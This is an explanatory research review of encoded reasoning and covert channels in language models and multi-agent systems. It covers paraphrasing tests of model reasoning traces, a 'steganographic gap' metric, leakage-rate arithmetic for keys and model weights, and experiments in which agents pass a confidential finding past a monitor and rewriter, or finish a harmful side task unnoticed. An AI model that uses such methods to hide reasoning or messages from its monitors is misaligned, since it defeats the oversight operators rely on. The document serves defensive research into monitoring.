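| Training data | 10,000 math traces | 11,000 math traces |
| Paraphraser | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Test problems | MATH, 1,500 samples | AIME 2025, 16 answers per question |
| Difference between the copies | Very small | Very small |

Roger also checked whether the traces helped only by giving the model more time to compute. Copies trained to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering did poorly, as did copies trained to answer after an empty trace, so the content of the reasoning mattered.

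Deleting words at random gave a less clear result. Deleting 5% slightly reduced performance and deleting 20% reduced it much more, but the drop was about the same for original and paraphrased traces. Deleting words could break a fragile code, but it also makes ordinary reasoning harder to learn.

### How much hidden reasoning the result rules out

In a comment on the post, Roger estimated how much hidden reasoning could be present despite the small difference. The estimate assumes that the loss is proportional to the share of the code that the paraphraser destroys:

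contribution of hidden reasoning ≤ difference between the copies / share of the code destroyed.

Roger read the paraphrases and judged that they had broken at least 20% of any link between wording and reasoning. The difference was about 1.4 points, so hidden reasoning could contribute at most 1.4 / 0.2 = 7 points, while reasoning as a whole added more than 50. Roger added that a difference of 5 points in a future model would be very concerning, because by the same calculation hidden reasoning could contribute up to 25 points.

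Seven points is too precise a limit. With 1,500 answers from each copy, chance could shift the difference by two or three points in either direction, and dividing by 0.2 multiplies this error by five. A cautious limit is closer to 20 points, which is still less than half of the benefit from reasoning. The 20% figure is also a guess. If the paraphraser destroyed only 5% of the code, the limit would be 28 points even without sampling error, and if it destroyed none, the test would set no limit.

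Anthropic's later test has a similar problem with precision. The AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, has only 30 questions a year across its two exams. If one copy always solves a question and the other never does, that question alone makes a difference of 3.3 percentage points.

The paraphraser also made mistakes. In one of Roger's published examples, the model correctly calculates that the cosecant of 330° is −2 and then stops to double-check. The paraphrase keeps the calculation but replaces the pause with "This is wrong." The copy trained on such paraphrases learned to reject its own correct steps. This evidently reduced overall accuracy only slightly, but such errors could lower a model's score even if its reasoning contained no hidden code.

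### Caveats from the developers

Roger acknowledged that a paraphraser might change a code without destroying it. If it turned every numbered list into a bulleted one and vice versa, a student could learn the reversed code just as easily. Roger tried to prevent this by telling the paraphraser to standardize the style and by adding randomness to its word choice. A code might also have helped the original model discover good ways to reason during training, even if a student no longer needs the code to imitate that reasoning.

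The traces in Roger's test came from a model with a generous limit on how much it could write. A tighter limit would put more pressure on the model to compress its reasoning, and Roger agreed that this would be worth testing. Roger was more worried about codes in the meaning of the reasoning, which paraphrasing would not remove, than about codes in the wording, but guessed that current models use both equally little.

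To save resources, Anthropic tested a version of Claude Opus 4.6 from before the end of training. It expects that the final version would give similar results, because a code would probably emerge gradually and most of the reinforcement learning was already done. It concludes, for math tasks only, that "most" of the information the model uses from its traces is likely to be understandable to people.

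The company also tries not to reward or punish the content of the traces during reinforcement learning, since doing so could teach a model to disguise its reasoning. A technical error broke this rule in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes, mostly late in training. Opus 4.6 also first learned to reason partly from the traces of earlier Claude models, so it could in principle have inherited a habit that its own reinforcement learning did not create.

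### Why both outcomes are ambiguous

Anwar and colleagues argue that the retraining test is unreliable whatever its result. If the two copies perform equally well, there may be no code, or the paraphraser may have left the code in place so that both copies learned it. It is also possible that neither copy learned the code because 10,000 examples were too few to teach a base model to write and read it. As in subliminal learning, the amount of data can determine whether a student model picks up a faint pattern.

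If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a code. It may also have dropped ordinary steps of reasoning, or produced text that is harder for a base model to imitate.

Their experiment with six signals in loan summaries supports part of this argument. Both Anthropic documents give the same example of hidden reasoning, in which a model stores one bit by choosing a numbered or a bulleted list. This choice was one of the six signals, and it survived almost intact under the mild paraphrasing prompt, which was adapted from Roger's. However, the paraphraser was a different model from Anthropic's, and it rewrote loan summaries, not math. By 2026, Anthropic had also changed its own prompt so that the paraphraser copied fewer long passages.

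Anwar and colleagues accept that mathematical reasoning probably leaves less room for codes carried by the meaning of the text. There is still some room, because even the choice of which method to try first can be a signal.

Their conclusion goes somewhat too far. They measured what paraphrasing does to codes they had planted, but didn't run the retraining test on a model with a known code. Finding no difference is still evidence against any code that the paraphraser would have destroyed and the student could have learned. Researchers could find out how many codes meet both conditions by planting some in the traces and repeating the whole test. If a planted code produced no difference between the copies, a similar result for a real model would be weak evidence that it had no code.

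### Measuring the steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues propose measuring the steganographic gap instead, which requires no rewriting. The researcher picks a task with known answers and a way to score it, such as the percentage of correct answers. For each of the two readers, the receiver and a trusted monitor, the value of the text is

*I*(reader) = best score with the text − best score without it.

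The gap is the difference between the two values:

gap = *I*(receiver) − *I*(monitor).

Dividing the gap by the value to the receiver gives the normalized gap:

normalized gap = 1 − *I*(monitor) / *I*(receiver).

When both the gap and the value to the receiver are positive, the normalized gap is the share of the text's value that only the receiver can use. It is 0 if the monitor benefits as much as the receiver, and 1 if the monitor gains nothing.

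Subtracting the score without the text corrects for differences in ability between readers, since a strong receiver may solve most of the problems unaided. The correction is imperfect because a weak monitor has more to gain from a clear explanation. In one experiment with legible traces, a small monitor benefited more than the larger model that had written them, which made the gap negative.

The measure needs no collection of innocent texts, because both readers see the same text and neither has to judge whether it looks normal. It can therefore detect a code whose output is statistically identical to ordinary writing. But the researcher needs a task with known answers, a way to show the text to each reader separately, and a safe setting for observing what they do. The effect also has to appear during the test, so a receiver that stores a hidden instruction and acts on it a week later would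 show no gap.

A single hidden bit can produce a large gap if it settles a yes-or-no decision. Bits that don't bear on the task produce no gap, even if there are thousands of them. For an operator worried about a strategic sender, the gap is often more informative than capacity, provided the task reflects the harm the operator fears.

### A code for coin flips

To test the measure, Anwar and colleagues trained versions of a model to track a coin's state through a series of flips. One version reasoned without codewords, another learned two codewords for the coin's state, and a third learned those two plus two more. They then used different versions as receiver and monitor. The monitor's value in the first and last rows of the table can be calculated from the other figures.

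| Codewords the receiver uses | Codewords the monitor knows | Value to the receiver (points) | Value to the monitor (points) | Normalized gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 52 | 4 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 2 | 52 | 37 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0 | 50 | 15 | 0.70 |

The trace from the model with four codewords raised that model's score by 52 points but barely raised the score of a monitor with none of the codewords. When the same version served as both receiver and monitor, the gap between the two gains was close to zero, as expected.

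The number of codewords a monitor is missing does not predict the gap. The monitor is missing two in both of the last two rows, but the gap is 0.29 in one and 0.70 in the other. A monitor that has learned part of a code can probably use it to interpret the rest. Operators therefore have to measure how well a monitor reads a text rather than infer it from what the monitor has learned.

### Dependence on the monitor and the task

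A more advanced monitor can leave a larger gap. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a simple cipher while writing programs with a hidden backdoor, then tested how well other models could find the secret input that activated it. Monitors based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than monitors based on GPT-5. Their similarity to the sender may have helped them read the cipher, or GPT-5 may have been less likely to help with the task. Either way, an operator should compare several monitors before deciding that a text contains something hidden.

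Giving the monitor more time to reason about a trace also narrowed the gap in the coin-flip test, and the monitor more often worked out what the codewords meant. A gap therefore shows what a particular monitor failed to read in the time it had, and the same monitor might read more if given longer.

The choice of task matters just as much. In another experiment, the researchers scrambled the letters in math reasoning but left the digits readable. The gap for predicting the answer stayed near zero, because the monitor could follow the numbers. Some of the traces also contained sentences, inserted by the researchers, indicating that the model knew it was being tested. The gap for detecting those sentences rose sharply as the researchers scrambled more words. An operator who tested only answer prediction would have concluded that nothing was hidden in the traces.

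The measure found gaps of 27 to 52 points for all six loan-summary signals, including the two carried by the summaries' meaning. Part of these gaps came from unfamiliar style rather than hidden information. For the formatting signal with the 52-point gap, the monitor was right only 48% of the time, well below the roughly 70% achievable from the applicants' finances alone. Its accuracy rose to 65% when it first rewrote each summary in its own style, so unfamiliar style accounted for about 17 of the 52 points.

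The receiver can also distort the measurement by deliberately doing badly. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is harder than on an ordinary test, because a receiver that ignored the text completely would look suspicious. To avoid suspicion, it would have to do about as well as the monitor, whose ability it may not know. Anwar and colleagues have not tested this defense against a model trying to defeat it.

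### Making a trace clearer to the monitor

A paraphraser can close the gap by making the text less useful to the receiver or more useful to the monitor. Anwar and colleagues trained a small paraphraser on coin-flip traces, and it made the traces more useful to the monitor. A second paraphraser, trained to preserve the answer but not rewarded for closing the gap, did not make the traces much clearer to the monitor.

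A rewriter that sees only the text cannot increase the mutual information between the text and the answer. But a text can contain information that a particular reader cannot extract, as with the loan summaries. The trained paraphraser put information that was already in the trace into a form that the monitor could use.

Another approach is to train the model to write clearer reasoning traces. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. Their method uses no monitor during training, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy or evade a particular one. It improved monitoring of models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor because of compression, training against a monitor, or training on artificial documents. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

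In principle, a coded trace can be as informative about the output as a plain one, so the reward alone does not guarantee legibility. The improvement in monitors is better evidence that the traces are legible. An operator who trains models this way should still test whether a monitor can use the traces for the tasks that matter.

### Evidence about deployed models

The evidence so far suggests that deployed Claude models do little of their mathematical reasoning in a code that paraphrasing would remove. It supports much weaker conclusions about other tasks, other developers' models, and codes carried by a text's meaning. Anwar and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that Anthropic was the only leading developer that had publicly reported tests to rule out encoded reasoning. They also cite an odd passage of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 as text that could be either a code or a harmless quirk.

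Tests of what models can do on request are mostly reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) reports that leading reasoning models have little control over how they write their traces. A model that can't change how it writes its reasoning when asked will probably have trouble disguising it. *NEST* concludes from its tests that operators of language-model agents don't yet need to monitor for steganography, but recommends continued testing because models are getting better at it. Both studies predate the strongest models of late 2026.

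A code can also develop without a deliberate plan. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) reports that when training penalized certain strings in a model's reasoning, the model replaced them with others and kept solving the task in the same way. This is why the absence of training pressure on the traces matters so much to Anthropic's case, and why a test on one model provides little evidence about a model trained differently.

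Models can also keep information from a monitor by leaving it out of their reasoning. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, a model had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without making a weaker monitor suspicious. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning in 74% of cases, and Opus 4.6 in 26%. When the monitor could read its reasoning, Opus 4.6 completed the side task unnoticed 18% of the time. Anthropic suggests that the newer model either referred to the task less suspiciously or avoided mentioning it. If it wrote nothing about the task, a paraphraser would have nothing to remove, and a retraining test on math problems could not detect the omission.

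In December 2026, Shiromani and colleagues, in *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects*, proposed detecting whether a model can reason in a code from the effect that training on one task has on its performance in another. They argued that knowing this would help in assessing a model's safety, because a model with the ability could defeat monitors that read its traces. Anthropic's retraining test checks only whether a model relied on a code in the traces collected. A model could have the ability without having used it in those traces, and evidence of the ability would not show that a deployed model uses it.

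Hidden messages between agents are a separate problem from hidden reasoning within one model. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* reports that, under standard conditions, the models it tested could not encode even short messages without a monitor noticing. They could when they had an unmonitored scratchpad and could agree on a code beforehand. An operator can withhold both by monitoring the agents' scratchpads and limiting their other contact, but agents with shared files or long-term memory may already have both.

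## How many hidden bits remain across a large system

A few hidden bits per message can add up in a system that sends millions of messages. An operator can estimate the total by multiplying the leakage per kilobyte by the amount of text the agents send, then compare it with the number of bits a given harm requires. The leakage per kilobyte is the least certain of the three quantities, because it has been measured only for particular hiding schemes.

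### The entropy bound

A text cannot carry more hidden bits than its own entropy. Suppose a receiver can always recover a random payload of *n* bits from a text. The text is then also an encoding of the payload, and Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no encoding of *n* random bits can average fewer than *n* bits. The text's entropy must therefore be at least *n*. Dividing by length gives

hidden bits per character ≤ entropy of the text / number of characters.

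Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use this bound to protect a model's weights from theft. They consider an attacker who controls the server that runs the model and hides pieces of the weights in its answers to users. The server normally picks each token at random, and a number called the seed determines the random picks. The defense has four steps:

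1. Log every question and answer with its seed.
2. Have a separate, trusted computer check a random sample of answers using the same seeds.
3. At each position, find the set *A* of tokens that an honest server could have produced.
4. Add up log₂ |*A*| over all positions, which gives the most that an attacker could hide without failing the check.

If computers repeated calculations exactly, each set would contain one token and the total would be zero. In practice, rounding differences leave a choice of tokens at about 2% of positions. For one 30-billion-parameter model, the check cut the information an attacker could steal to less than 0.5% of the original amount. Stealing a one-terabyte model through one terabyte of traffic a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

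This check catches a server that tampers with the model's output, but not a model that hides information itself. An agent that hides a message in its wording will produce the same wording when the trusted computer repeats the run. For agents, the relevant limit is therefore the entropy of ordinary prose. Roger and Greenblatt's measurements of Llama 2 answers work out to 615 bits of entropy per kilobyte for the open-ended instructions and 646 for the mathematics problems. Both are about 200 times the three bits that survived paraphrasing.

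The capacity of paraphrased text is the most hidden information that any scheme could get through, so measuring six schemes gives a lower bound. The entropy bound limits every scheme, but perhaps no scheme can reach it once a paraphraser has replaced most of the wording. By contrast, Rinberg and colleagues note that existing methods can hide almost as many bits as the text's entropy if the text arrives unchanged.

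### The estimates in one unit

The table converts the main estimates to hidden bits per kilobyte, meaning 1,000 visible characters of English.

| Where the payload is | Bits per kilobyte | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Characters, raw Unicode | 7,090 | Calculated |
| Characters, after the combined fold | None detected | Measured |
| Order of keys in unsorted JSON | About 110 | Calculated |
| Prose, before any rewriting | 615 to 646 | Bound |
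| Prose, paraphrased in the 2023 benchmark | 3 | Measured |
| Prose, paraphrased by Claude Sonnet 4 | About 7 | Calculated from measured accuracy |
| Choice of content in a one-kilobyte note | 9.9 | Calculated |

The JSON figure assumes records of ten keys and 200 characters, so a kilobyte holds five records with 21.8 bits each. A single 50-key record filling the same kilobyte could carry 214 bits.

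Raw Unicode can carry more hidden bits than the bound for prose because the bound depends on which texts the channel lets through. Invisible characters and look-alikes raise the entropy by multiplying the number of different texts that look the same to a reader. For the combined fold, Nemecek and colleagues tested only whether a detector could find a watermark, so "none detected" does not prove that nothing remains.

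The rows overlap, so an operator can't add them up. The entropy of prose, for example, already includes choices of content. After an operator normalizes characters, sorts keys and paraphrases, only the last three rows remain, at roughly 3 to 10 bits per kilobyte. The total could be somewhat higher if wording and content both carry a payload.

### From kilobytes to a daily total

At three bits per kilobyte, a one-bit signal needs about a third of a kilobyte of text, and a 128-bit encryption key needs about 43 kilobytes. If 1,000 agents each write a megabyte a day, together they can leak up to 3 million bits a day, or 375 kilobytes, which is as much text as a short novel. Each agent's share is 375 bytes, or about 60 words.

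The total is a maximum because it counts every payload once and assumes that someone collects them all. A receiver that reads only one agent's messages gets that agent's 375 bytes. The payloads could be combined in a shared file or by a coordinating agent that reads everything.

The result also depends heavily on the rate. The same agents could leak about 77 megabytes a day at the entropy bound for prose, or 886 megabytes a day with raw Unicode, which is almost as much as they openly write.

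Estimating hidden bits per message instead of per kilobyte can raise the total. If each agent's megabyte consists of 200-character notes that still carry two hidden bits each, the system leaks 10 million bits a day, or 1.25 megabytes, which is more than three times the per-kilobyte estimate. Operators should plan for the larger total.

### Harms that need one bit and harms that need millions

One bit can reveal whether a patient has a certain diagnosis or whether a monitor is switched on. An agent can also use one bit to signal another agent to start something that both have already planned. Passwords, encryption keys and street addresses take tens or hundreds of bits. Stealing a collection of images, a customer database or a model's weights takes millions or more.

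*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* also distinguishes systems that fail if a small, fixed amount of information gets out from those that fail only if information leaks continuously at a high enough rate. Moskowitz and Kang, in *Covert Channels*, likewise argue that capacity alone is not enough to judge how dangerous a channel is, and propose using a "small message criterion" as well.

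*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) illustrates the difference with two cases. In the first, a computer processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of about 2.1 million bits each, and a covert channel carries 10,000 bits per second. The channel leaks at most 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, and an audit would probably notice a channel used for that long. Gligor considers this threat negligible. In the second, a computer generates 64-bit keys that stay valid for an eight-hour session. A channel of only 0.1 bits per second leaks a key in less than 11 minutes, and the thief can use it for the rest of the session.

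The next table applies the three-bit rate to payloads of different sizes, assuming that each agent writes a megabyte a day at a steady pace and that the 1,000 agents split the payload without overlap.

| Payload | Bits | Text needed | One agent | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no signal | 1 | 0.33 kilobytes | 29 seconds | Under a second |
| Encryption key | 128 | 43 kilobytes | 61 minutes | 4 seconds |
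| One satellite image | 2.1 million | 700 megabytes | 1.9 years | 17 hours |
| One-terabyte model | 8 trillion | 2.7 million gigabytes | 7.3 million years | 7,300 years |

Paraphrasing at this rate protects model weights well in such a system, but a large AI provider sends far more text. At the 1,000 gigabytes a day that Rinberg and colleagues assume, leaking a terabyte of weights would take about seven years. They point out that a model stolen over months or years may no longer be worth much by the time the thief has all of it. Paraphrasing at the same rate gives almost no protection to a key and none to a yes-or-no answer.

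### Government limits of one and 100 bits per second

The US Department of Defense faced a similar problem with computers that handled both secret and less secret data. Its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, published in 1983 and adopted as a standard in December 1985, accepted that some covert channels would remain. One section, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, explains that some slow channels are so deeply built into a system that removing them would cost too much, and that slowing channels down often slows legitimate users too. It therefore sets rough limits:

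- Above 100 bits per second, a channel counts as "high" bandwidth, and a system that handles classified data should not contain one. Many computer terminals of the time ran at about this speed.
- Below 1 bit per second, a channel is acceptable in most settings.
- Above 0.1 bits per second, the system should be able to audit the channel's use wherever possible.

In a guide that the government's National Computer Security Center published to explain these criteria, Gligor supports their intent but notes that no specific policy justifies the values of 0.1 and 1 bit per second. He recommends setting limits only after analyzing the threat where the system will run. For the 64-bit keys, he suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, so that leaking a key takes longer than the session lasts. For the satellite images, 10,000 bits per second or more would be acceptable.

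The official limits apply to one channel at a time, so they suit agents poorly. At three bits per kilobyte, an agent that writes a megabyte a day leaks about 0.035 bits per second, which is too slow to require an audit. A thousand such agents leak 35 bits per second, far above the guideline's acceptable level. Gligor notes that the bandwidths of parallel channels add up. The criteria neither require nor recommend counting them together, but the guide recommends doing so when analyzing threats.

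Under the guide, evaluators should also estimate a channel's maximum bandwidth, assuming no noise and no other programs running. Three bits per kilobyte is an average from a few schemes, not a maximum. Using the entropy bound for prose instead, a single agent could leak about 7 bits per second, which would exceed the limit.

A limit per second is also an awkward fit for agents, whose leakage depends on how much they write. A more useful limit follows from Gligor's example of the keys:

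highest tolerable rate = bits in the secret / kilobytes sent before the secret expires.

If an agent writes 1,000 kilobytes a day and its operator replaces a 128-bit key daily, hidden messages must carry less than 0.128 bits per kilobyte to avoid leaking the whole key before it is replaced. That limit is about 1/23 of the rate that survived paraphrasing in 2023. The safe limit is lower still, because a thief who has half the key can guess the rest far more easily. If the secret never expires, as with a diagnosis, the tolerable rate is practically zero, and the operator has to keep the secret away from agents that might leak it.

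The older standard relies on auditing for channels that are too fast to ignore but impractical to remove. Gligor warns that audit records generally can't reveal what leaked, because the sender can encrypt it first, and that covert use can be hard to tell from innocent use. Auditors don't have to check every message, though. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that if 1% of messages hide something, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The sample has to be unpredictable, and the auditor still has to recognize the message as suspicious.

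### The square root law

A sender who wants to stay undetected often faces a tighter limit than capacity. According to the square root law of steganography, the amount that an imperfect scheme can safely hide grows only with the square root of the amount of text, so a sender with four times as much text can hide only twice as much.

The reason is the same arithmetic that lets a watermark detector find a weak signal in a long text, but here it helps the monitor. Suppose an agent chooses between two synonyms *n* times, and normally picks the first one 75% of the time. A careless sender uses *k* of these choices to hide random-looking bits, so in those cases each word appears half the time. The first word then appears 0.25*k* times fewer than expected. The standard deviation due to chance is √(0.75 · 0.25 · *n*), or about 0.43√*n*. The shift, in standard deviations, is

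*z* ≈ 0.25*k* / (0.43√*n*) ≈ 0.58*k*/√*n*.

If the monitor raises an alarm at a *z* of 4, the sender has to keep *k* below about 6.9√*n*. With 10,000 choices, the sender can use about 690, or 6.9% of them. With a million choices, the limit is about 6,900, or 0.69%. A hundred times as much text therefore allows only ten times the payload.

The exact form of the law varies. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) explains that a sender who can safely alter about √*n* symbols can hide about √*n* · log *n* bits. The extra log *n* factor arises because the positions of the changes also carry information. This factor depends on the text arriving without noise, and an early proof of the law for a warden who adds noise does not include it. A rewriter that changes words at random may also remove the factor.

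Experiments, mostly on images and other digital media, support the square root law. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) reports close agreement with it under four detection methods, and *The square root law of steganography* (Ker, 2017) calls it a robust rule of thumb for imperfect schemes. But the law describes only how the safe payload grows, not how large it is. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) found that the law can't be used as it stands because covers differ too much. A uniform image hides changes much less well than a heavily textured one, and terse reports may similarly hide less than loosely written essays.

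### When the law fails

The law doesn't apply to a sender who can imitate normal text perfectly. In the example, a sender who knew the 75% rate could encode the payload so that the first word still appeared 75% of the time. Each choice would then carry about 0.81 bits, and the monitor couldn't detect the payload by counting words. The payload could grow in direct proportion to the length of the text.

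Researchers disagree about whether the hidden payload can realistically grow in proportion to the size of the cover. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* argues that perfectly secure schemes for complex media will probably never exist, because neither the sender nor the warden knows the statistics of such media perfectly. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) points to models with proportional growth and attributes the conflict to different views of what counts as a realistic scheme. The jammer paper adds that a sender who can write the cover text, instead of altering an existing one, can exceed the square root limit.

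Language models make the exception more plausible. Anyone who runs a model can read the exact probability of each next token, so a compromised server can match the normal statistics closely. An agent that only writes text cannot read its own probabilities, and would probably disturb them if it tried to use a code. The square root law is therefore a reasonable guide for agents that invent their own codes, but not for an attacker who controls token sampling.

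The law also assumes that the monitor has an accurate baseline for normal messages and combines all the evidence. If an operator tests 1,000 agents separately, the group can hide 1,000 times as much as one agent without being detected. Testing all their messages together reduces this to about 32 times as much, the square root of 1,000. This reduction applies if the agents share a code that shifts the same statistic in the same direction, since different codes could cancel out or blur the shift. The baseline must also be stable, but normal messages change whenever the operator updates the model or gives the agents new tasks.

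The rate at which a sender can leak bits without detection also falls over time in the same way. Suppose the 1,000 agents leak 3 million bits on the first day, just within the limit. After 100 days, they could have leaked only 30 million bits without detection, rather than 300 million, and their average rate would have fallen to 0.3 bits per kilobyte. This makes stealing large files much slower, but a sender can still pass on a single bit in one short message, long before the monitor has enough text to notice a pattern.

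## Rewriting and monitoring messages in a working team of agents

When a program rewrites every message that a team of agents send each other, the team often does its job less well, most of all when the agents need each other's exact words. Estimates of leakage don't measure this effect.

### The ChatDev experiment

In ChatDev, language-model agents act as the staff of a small software company and build programs by messaging each other. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, report an experiment in which a paraphraser rewrote those messages. The agents attempted five small programs ten times each under three conditions. The table counts full passes and outright failures, and the remaining attempts were partial successes.

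| Program | No paraphrasing | Plain paraphrasing | Context-aware paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painter | 7 passed, 2 failed | 0 passed, 6 failed | 1 passed, 9 failed |
| WordExpand | 4 passed, 2 failed | 1 passed, 5 failed | 2 passed, 4 failed |
| MazeGenerator | 2 passed, 4 failed | 1 passed, 3 failed | 0 passed, 5 failed |
| 2048 | 2 passed, 5 failed | 2 passed, 6 failed | 0 passed, 5 failed |
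| Poker | 0 passed, 3 failed | 0 passed, 10 failed | 0 passed, 10 failed |
| All 50 attempts | 15 passed, 16 failed | 4 passed, 30 failed | 3 passed, 33 failed |

If paraphrasing made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 15 passes and 4 would occur by chance in only about one in a hundred such experiments. Most of the harm was to two programs, Painter and Poker. Painter accounts for 7 of the 11 passes lost to plain paraphrasing, and Poker went from seven partial successes to none. The difference between 4 and 3 passes is far too small to show which paraphraser is worse. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also report that some covert channels survived the paraphrasing, though the table covers only the quality of the work.

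The losses probably occur because so much of a software message has to arrive exactly as the sender wrote it. If one agent defines a function as `load_maze` and a paraphraser changes it to "the maze loader", the next agent has to guess the name, and a wrong guess crashes the program. File paths, version numbers and quoted error messages must also stay exact. Paraphrasing does less harm to ordinary prose, where a reader can usually work out what a loose synonym means.

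Small errors also add up over a project. When Anwar and colleagues tested paraphrasers on loan summaries, the mild one altered the content of about 3% of the summaries and the aggressive one at least 12%. If messages between programmers were altered at the same rates and a project took twenty messages, the mild paraphraser would leave every message intact in about 54% of projects, and the aggressive one in at most 8%.

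Current agents might do better. The case study cites a 2024 post, *Secret Collusion*, for the performance penalty, so the agents probably used models from that year or earlier. Even without paraphrasing, they passed only 30% of the time. A stronger agent can notice that two names don't match, run the program and fix it. But agents now take on much longer projects, which create more opportunities for error. No one seems to have published a repeat of the test with newer models.

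### Agents that adapt to the rewriter

The closest newer experiment uses pairs of agents and measures the hidden message more than the agents' work. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a confidential finding (which of four network connections was malicious) and told it not to reveal the finding. Its partner had to choose a connection to block. A monitor read every update before delivery.

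Over 60 rounds, pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents still learned to pass on the finding through the wording of ordinary updates. By the end, the partner chose correctly 98.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The monitor approved every final update.

When a separate copy of Sol rewrote those final updates, accuracy fell to 45%. By the 2023 capacity formula, capacity fell from about 1.9 bits per message to 0.14.

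Rewriting was much less effective when it was in place from the first round. In three further games the partner still reached 75%, 87.5% and 87.5%, or 0.8 to 1.3 bits per message, compared with 100% in matched games without rewriting. Every pair found a way to communicate through the rewriter, though three games is a small sample. Schulz's concern about paraphrasing during training therefore also applies to agents whose weights never change. An operator who tests a rewriter on old messages may greatly overestimate how well it works.

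The channel depended on the partner's memory of earlier rounds. Without it, the partner read the unaltered updates correctly only 26.2% of the time. With only the last eight rounds, it was right 95.6% of the time, so shortening a long history may not help unless the operator removes nearly all of it.

The rewriter also introduced factual errors, in one case describing available logs as under active review. Such errors don't explain the fall in accuracy, though. Dineen and colleagues identified 28 rewrites that kept the facts of a well-supported original, and the partner was right on only 12 of them (43%).

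### Where the rewriter sits and what it may copy

*Secret Collusion* describes the rewriter as a security agent that rewrites messages before they reach the receiver. It has to cover all text that passes between agents, including shared files and stored notes. The operator should control its instructions, and the agents should be unable to bypass it.

The rewriter should also get as little information as possible. In the experiment by Dineen and colleagues, it received only the message and the public report that the message summarized. A rewriter that has never received the confidential finding can't reveal it through its own choice of words. This is a reason not to give it the sender's sources, even if they would help it restore omitted facts.

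It makes sense for a program to save the raw message, normalize its characters and re-encode its structured fields before a model paraphrases the prose. A second program can then check that the protected parts are unchanged. The ChatDev results suggest protecting much of the message, but every protected part leaves the sender some room to hide information. The table lists ways to limit that room.

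| Part of the message | Treatment | What the sender still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Name of an existing file or function | Check that it exists, then copy it | Which one to mention |
| New name | Require a naming convention, then copy it | Most of the name |
| Code | Apply a standard formatter and paraphrase the comments | Names and structure |
| Number | Round to the precision that the task needs | The rounded value |
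| Quotation | Fetch the passage again from its source | Which passage to quote |
| Ordinary prose | Paraphrase | The content |

Checking names against a list greatly reduces how much hidden information they can carry. A reference to one of 500 existing files can carry at most log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, whereas an invented name of 20 letters could carry up to 94. But programmers have to invent names all the time, so a software team can't allow only listed names.

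At the other extreme, a receiver may need only one of a few fixed values. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) tested such a case. A small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, read a synthetic incident record and wrote a short message, and a program used the message to pick one of 16 routes for the incident. The researchers altered the sender so that its messages also revealed a private bit from the record. A decoder recovered the bit from all 8,192 test messages, and routing accuracy barely changed (98.6%, compared with 98.9% for the honest sender).

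They then replaced each message with one of 17 fixed strings, one for each route and one for messages that named no valid route. The decoder's score fell to 49.95%, which is chance level. The receiver's decisions stayed the same in all 57,344 comparisons.

The protection doesn't depend on how the sender hides the bit. When the sender names the correct route, the record's true route fully determines the string, so the sender can leak anything else about the record only by choosing a wrong route. Pandey and colleagues prove that for a private bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 on every route, the leak is at most twice the error rate. With 1.4% of incidents misrouted, that is at most 0.028 bits per message. The limit holds even if the sender and receiver share a secret key. The protection doesn't help a receiver that needs free text.

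### Whether to trust the rewriter

A rewriter built on the same base model as the agents may share their associations. Dineen and colleagues asked Sol agents in each role, separately and before any contact, to match four values with four descriptions of the weather, and both roles favored the same order. A Sol rewriter probably makes the same associations and might preserve one in the new wording without recognizing it as a code. The rewriter in their games was Sol, and they didn't try another model, so it is unknown how much using the same model helped the agents.

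A rewriter from another developer is safer, for much the same reason as when an operator rewrites training data. It may understand the team's technical shorthand less well, which is another reason to protect names and code from rewriting.

A message may also contain instructions to the rewriter, such as to copy a passage word for word. A rewriter that followed them would let the payload through, and one with a memory might go on to alter messages between other agents. Because the rewriter reads every message, a successful attack on it could do more damage than an attack on any one member of the team.

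Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a design, CaMeL, that limits this kind of damage. One model plans the work from the user's request, while another reads untrusted data but can't use tools. A separate program checks each action against security rules. In a benchmark, CaMeL stopped nearly all the planted instructions and performed comparably on the tasks. Protecting a whole network of agents this way is still an open problem.

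A rewriter can use part of this design. It needs no tools, no memory between messages and no output except the rewritten text. An ordinary program can check the length of that text and the protected fields. An instruction in a message can still change how that message is worded, but these limits confine the effect to that message.

### Why the monitor needs the originals

The operator should keep every original where the monitor can read it and the agents can't, because a good paraphraser removes useful evidence such as a clumsy code or a sudden change of style. Comparing the raw and normalized text shows which characters the rewriter removed. When the rewriter paraphrases prose, the originals also let the operator check whether a wrong number came from the sender or the rewriter.

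However, even a monitor with all the originals may learn little from them. Pandey and colleagues compared honest messages with those of their altered sender. They scored monitors by AUC (0.5 is guessing):

- Monitors that looked at the structure of a message, its characters or how predictable its wording was scored 0.49 to 0.50.
- A monitor that knew how the researchers had altered the sender scored 0.645 on single messages and 0.972 on sets of 16.
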